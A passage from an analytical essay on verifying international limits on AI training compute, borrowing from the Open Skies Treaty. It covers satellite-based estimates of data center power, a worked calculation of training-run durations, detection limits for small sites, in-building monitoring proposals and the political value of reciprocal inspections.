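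That figure is just under half, so Open Skies is not unusual in being multilateral and having no inspectorate. Its scale is more unusual, as 34 states regularly flew over one another's territory. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that large groups need neutral inspectors because hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate. Open Skies provides evidence both for and against that argument. Dividing the quotas each year made mutual flights manageable for a large group, but it also meant that the Georgian dispute could stop them.

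They also argue that neutral inspectors' findings are harder for a government to dismiss as political. Open Skies avoided this problem by letting each member judge the photographs for itself. That would not work for a cap on training, because somebody has to decide whether a training run exceeded it.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organization for AI that would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, and send inspectors when something looked abnormal. They also want unusual computing activity to trigger challenge inspections automatically, because states have tended not to request them against a country with a powerful ally. Open Skies handled that problem more simply by making observation routine, so that no state had to accuse another.

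Staffing would be harder than in earlier regimes. International nuclear and chemical inspectors earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, according to the article, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. AI inspectors would also need to revise their procedures constantly, because AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. If member states supplied their own experts, as they do for Open Skies flights, national governments rather than the organization would have to compete with these companies' salaries.

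## Applying the treaty's rules to data centers

The Open Skies rules are worth copying only if aerial photographs reveal something useful, as they did with tanks near a border. For data centers, the best public evidence comes from commercial satellite images, which several groups now use to estimate how much computing power others own.

### What overhead images show

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the institute, which tracks the growth of AI, makes these estimates. Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure the fans. A statistical model, which Epoch AI built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, gives the capacity of each unit. Then

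IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

where IT power is the power that the computing equipment draws, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit.

Other estimates are rougher. Based on product specifications, true capacity could be double or half what the model predicts. The predictions have fallen between 77 and 118 per cent of the available reference figures, and Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. These checks probably overstate the model's accuracy a little, because Epoch AI tuned it on the same reference data. Misreading an image can cause a larger error than the model does. When analysts mistook the condensers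 at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings, each of which can hold tens of thousands of chips, have no obvious fans outside.

Epoch AI's analysts prefer images at 30 cm per pixel or sharper for counting fans. That is close to the treaty's limit for cameras, although the treaty measures sharpness differently. An Open Skies crew could therefore do much of this work with its existing equipment, but might struggle with the smallest fans.

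Images are most useful during construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares a company's announcements about a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with images of the site. In April 2025 the company announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork seems to have neared completion only around August. Images taken before the roof goes on can also show the interior layout, which analysts might use to estimate the number of rows of equipment.

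The same study includes a case that closely resembles an Open Skies flight, because outsiders used aerial photographs to check a stated limit. In 2024 the AI company xAI was eligible for permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Photographs from a flight commissioned for the purpose showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. But the turbines could be counted from the air because they stand outdoors, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that a satellite could have done the same job.

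Once a site is running, a photograph shows much less. Parked cars suggest only that staff are at work. Thermal images may show that a data center is in use, according to Scher and Thiergart, but ordinary satellite pictures are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. They also do not show who is renting the chips, or whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

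Even with a power estimate, an analyst can't work out a site's computing capacity without knowing which chips it uses, and no picture shows that. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts that site at 237 MW of IT power and the equivalent of about 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a site in Inner Mongolia, China, at 170 MW and the equivalent of about 81,000. The Omaha site has about 1.8 times as much computing capacity per megawatt because its chips are more efficient. An analyst who assumed the wrong chips would make a larger error than the cooling model usually does.

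Small sites are even harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report a test in which an automated classifier found every data center above 10 MW in satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts supports roughly 10,000 H100s, far above the 16-chip limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and even the sharper pictures taken from an aircraft wouldn't show the chips inside. The 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But the figure applies only when nobody is trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state works to conceal them.

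### A hypothetical site of 300 MW

Suppose that an observation flight photographs enough cooling for 300 MW of computing equipment. This site is hypothetical, though Omaha is not far off. If each chip and its share of the other equipment draws 1.5 kilowatts, the building holds about 200,000 chips. Let each chip be capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, and let the operator achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. Then

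200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^26 / (8 × 10^19) = 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days

A training run of 10^26 FLOP could start the day after one monthly flight and finish two weeks before the next. Allowing for errors in the power estimate does not rescue the monthly schedule:

| True IT power, if the estimate is 300 MW | Chips | Time to complete 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
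| 150 MW (half the estimate) | 100,000 | 29 days |
| 214 MW (lower by a factor of 1.4) | 143,000 | 20 days |
| 300 MW | 200,000 | 14.5 days |
| 420 MW (higher by a factor of 1.4) | 280,000 | 10 days |
| 600 MW (double the estimate) | 400,000 | 7 days |

The assumed chip speed is also conservative. Epoch AI puts an H100 at about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second in the 8-bit number format that it believes most leading training runs use. That speed would halve all the times in the table.

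The size threshold for training runs matters more than any of these factors. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training runs above a fixed size, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At the hypothetical site, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take three and a half hours, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would take almost five months. Monthly flights would pass over the site several times during the longer run, but even more frequent flights wouldn't let the crew recognize it, because the building would look much the same if the chips were serving customers.

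A limit of 10^26 operations might also miss many capable models. Kaplan (2026) wrote on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. A day later backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. That is a fair point, but it only narrows the problem. If capable models need less compute, negotiators have to set a lower limit, and shorter runs at smaller sites then matter too.

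Some developers are considering limits that are not based on compute. Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Aerial photographs cannot show a model's pretraining loss.

### The six rules, adapted

No published proposal contains a quota of flights or visits for data centers, so a reciprocal quota has to be extrapolated from the treaty. Giving two countries the same number of visits a year would expose a larger share of the sites in the country with fewer of them. Quotas in proportion to computing capacity would be fairer, but the two sides would first have to agree on how much capacity each has, which is part of what the visits are meant to establish. Quotas would also be difficult to apply because companies own most data centers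 and put some of them in third countries. Daley concedes that even an agreement between the United States and China would need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services.

The right to fly over a state's whole territory is the treaty rule that fits data centers best. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include aerial surveillance. Its weakness, they write, is that a state can refuse to let the aircraft in, and the states most able to build large hidden sites are also the most able to refuse. An Open Skies clause would remove the legal power to refuse, though applying it to AI is again a small extrapolation. The step after the flight would have to change, because Open Skies crews could not go inside the sites they flew over. Scher and colleagues want satellites and aircraft to look for large differences between what a state has declared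 and what it has built, and they want unusual power use to lead to an in-person inspection. Six of the eight proposals provide for challenge inspections.

The treaty's 72-hour notice period would not undermine flights that estimate a data center's power, because an operator cannot move a cooling tower in that time. It would be far too long for checking a workload, which an operator can stop in moments. For workloads, continuous measurement therefore takes the place of short notice. Daley argues that a system that detects a prohibited run after someone has copied the finished model "provides information, not a warning", and so asks for records that accumulate while a run is under way and a rapid process for challenging them.

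Of the treaty's rules, the cap on sensors has the most developed counterpart in proposals for data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images as a supplement and relies more on devices inside the building. Network taps vetted by both sides would intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with what the operator declared. Analog sensors, such as power meters, would check that the declared work adds up to the total the chips could have done. Many of these devices don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined opponent.

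Certifying monitoring equipment for data centers would also differ from certifying Open Skies sensors. Only the resolution of an Open Skies camera has to be limited, but a network tap captures everything that passes through it, so the limit has to be in the software that controls its output. An article in Lawfare describes how cryptography could help by letting one side run an agreed program on its private data and report only the result, with evidence that it used the right program and data. Both governments would need to examine the program and the hardware, which would probably take experts much longer than certifying an Open Skies aircraft.

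The proposal closest to the treaty's data sharing is the "Glass Perimeter" in *If you can't trust then verify*. Optical splitters would copy the signals entering and leaving a building, so both parties would receive the same traffic and could process it on their own computers. The idea is at an early stage, and it suits two parties better than the treaty's 34. Companies already sell pictures of data center roofs, so every member could reasonably receive copies of those, as with Open Skies film. Sharing network traffic that widely would be harder to justify. One possible extension of the treaty's approach would be to give every member the exterior images but only the conclusions from indoor measurements.

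Daley's joint technical secretariat would do some of the work of the Open Skies commission, which could approve better sensors without a treaty amendment. An AI body would need similar freedom to lower a compute limit as training became more efficient. If it decided by consensus, any member that benefited from an outdated limit could block the change. The limit could instead fall on a fixed schedule unless all members agreed to stop it, though no proposal here includes this. The body would also have to judge violations, and Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

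### If satellites can already look

The old objection that satellites make the flights unnecessary is stronger for data centers. A 2016 essay from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, noted that anyone could already buy satellite images at 25 cm resolution, sharper than the treaty's 30 cm limit. Epoch AI does its work without any government's permission.

Aircraft do have some technical advantages. They can photograph a building from the side, which might help with Amazon's data centers, where the cooling is hard to see from directly above. They can also carry thermal sensors close to a site, and the treaty already permits infrared scanners. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell when a data center starts operating.

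The better reply is that flights have political value. Unlike a satellite pass, a flight requires the host's consent, and other members can learn something from a refusal. The Stimson Center essay argued that this symbolic value grows in bad times, and noted that in 2015 the United States had shared its flights over Russia with nine other countries, including Ukraine. The United States still seems to value being invited, even though it has excellent satellites. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported in October that the Trump administration was pushing for such visits.

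The strength of a signal depends on how much the sender gives up. A government that agrees to let foreigners photograph a roof they can already see has given up very little, so the other side should not be very reassured. Agreeing to a power meter inside the building would be a stronger signal.

### Access and secrets

The more reassuring kinds of access also expose more. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Lamberth, Scharre and Daley all cite, use this trade-off to explain why arms control is rare. A state needs to see enough to know that its rival is complying, but what it sees may also reveal where the rival is vulnerable.

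The severity of the problem depends on the technology. Daley, drawing on Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, compares a missile silo with a fermenter. The silo is large, fixed and easy to recognize. The fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may be full of legitimate commercial secrets. A data center is as easy to spot from outside as a silo, but its purpose is as hard to determine as a fermenter's, because one cluster may serve customers, researchers, intelligence analysts and the military. To check whether a run stayed below a limit, an inspector may ask how many chips there are, how they connect and how heavily they are used. The answers also reveal how quickly the country could mobilize its computing power and which sites matter to its national security.

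The usual safeguard is to limit the sensors' capabilities, but the history of Open Skies only partly supports this approach. Around 2016, two senior American officers complained about Russia's new digital cameras, which the treaty's members had approved and which had to stay within the resolution limit. Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, who directed the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that the amount of data collected and the processing possible afterwards gave Russia "incredible foundational intelligence" on American infrastructure. The Stimson Center replied that the United States could fit the same cameras to its own aircraft for perhaps $45 million and had been slow to do so. Doing this would remove Russia's advantage, but American infrastructure would remain just as exposed. The resolution limit restricts the detail in each image, not what analysts can learn by combining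 many images.

Limiting what an answer reveals, as the cryptographic methods would, is more promising than limiting what an image shows. But Daley notes that recent work on minimal disclosure has measured and reduced leakage in only six narrow verification tasks, which is far from verifying a whole agreement with a hostile state. How much remaining doubt to accept would still be a political judgement, as it was in the test-ban debate. Opponents of a ban argued that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion. This was possible, but how much it mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. The 10 MW floor for detecting data centers could easily lead to a similar dispute.

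### Starting without a treaty

The United States and Russia both withdrew from Open Skies, and a similar AI agreement would be just as easy to leave. States could respond by acting without waiting for an agreement. Lamberth and Scharre find that an arms control agreement's legal status has little effect on whether it succeeds, and that states comply mostly because they fear that others will respond in kind. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Informal arrangements can therefore work without ratification, but they may also collapse quickly once one side stops complying.

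*Verification Without a Treaty*, a UNIDIR report (Patton and Podvig, 2025), describes such arrangements for arms control and space security and calls them "demonstrative verification". *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter essay by Panda with James McKeon (2026), proposes an "expert verification exchange" for AI and advises preparing the technical work even while a political opening seems unlikely. Both writers come from the nuclear field, where they think the main obstacles to verification have been political, and they expect AI to be similar. Their case for technical work makes sense as an argument about timing, since political openings can be short and verification methods take years to test.

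Daley cites as a precedent the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Verification for AI is needed sooner, so Daley proposes short cycles of testing to find out what each method detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. These tests might begin as parallel national or unofficial exercises.

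An early step, extrapolating from Open Skies, could be a practice flight. The United States and China could each invite the other to photograph one declared data center, estimate its power from the cooling equipment, and compare the estimate with the operator's meter. Epoch AI has been able to check its cooling model against a known capacity only twice, so two more checks would be useful in themselves. The hosts would reveal little beyond a number that satellite analysts can already estimate to within a factor of two.
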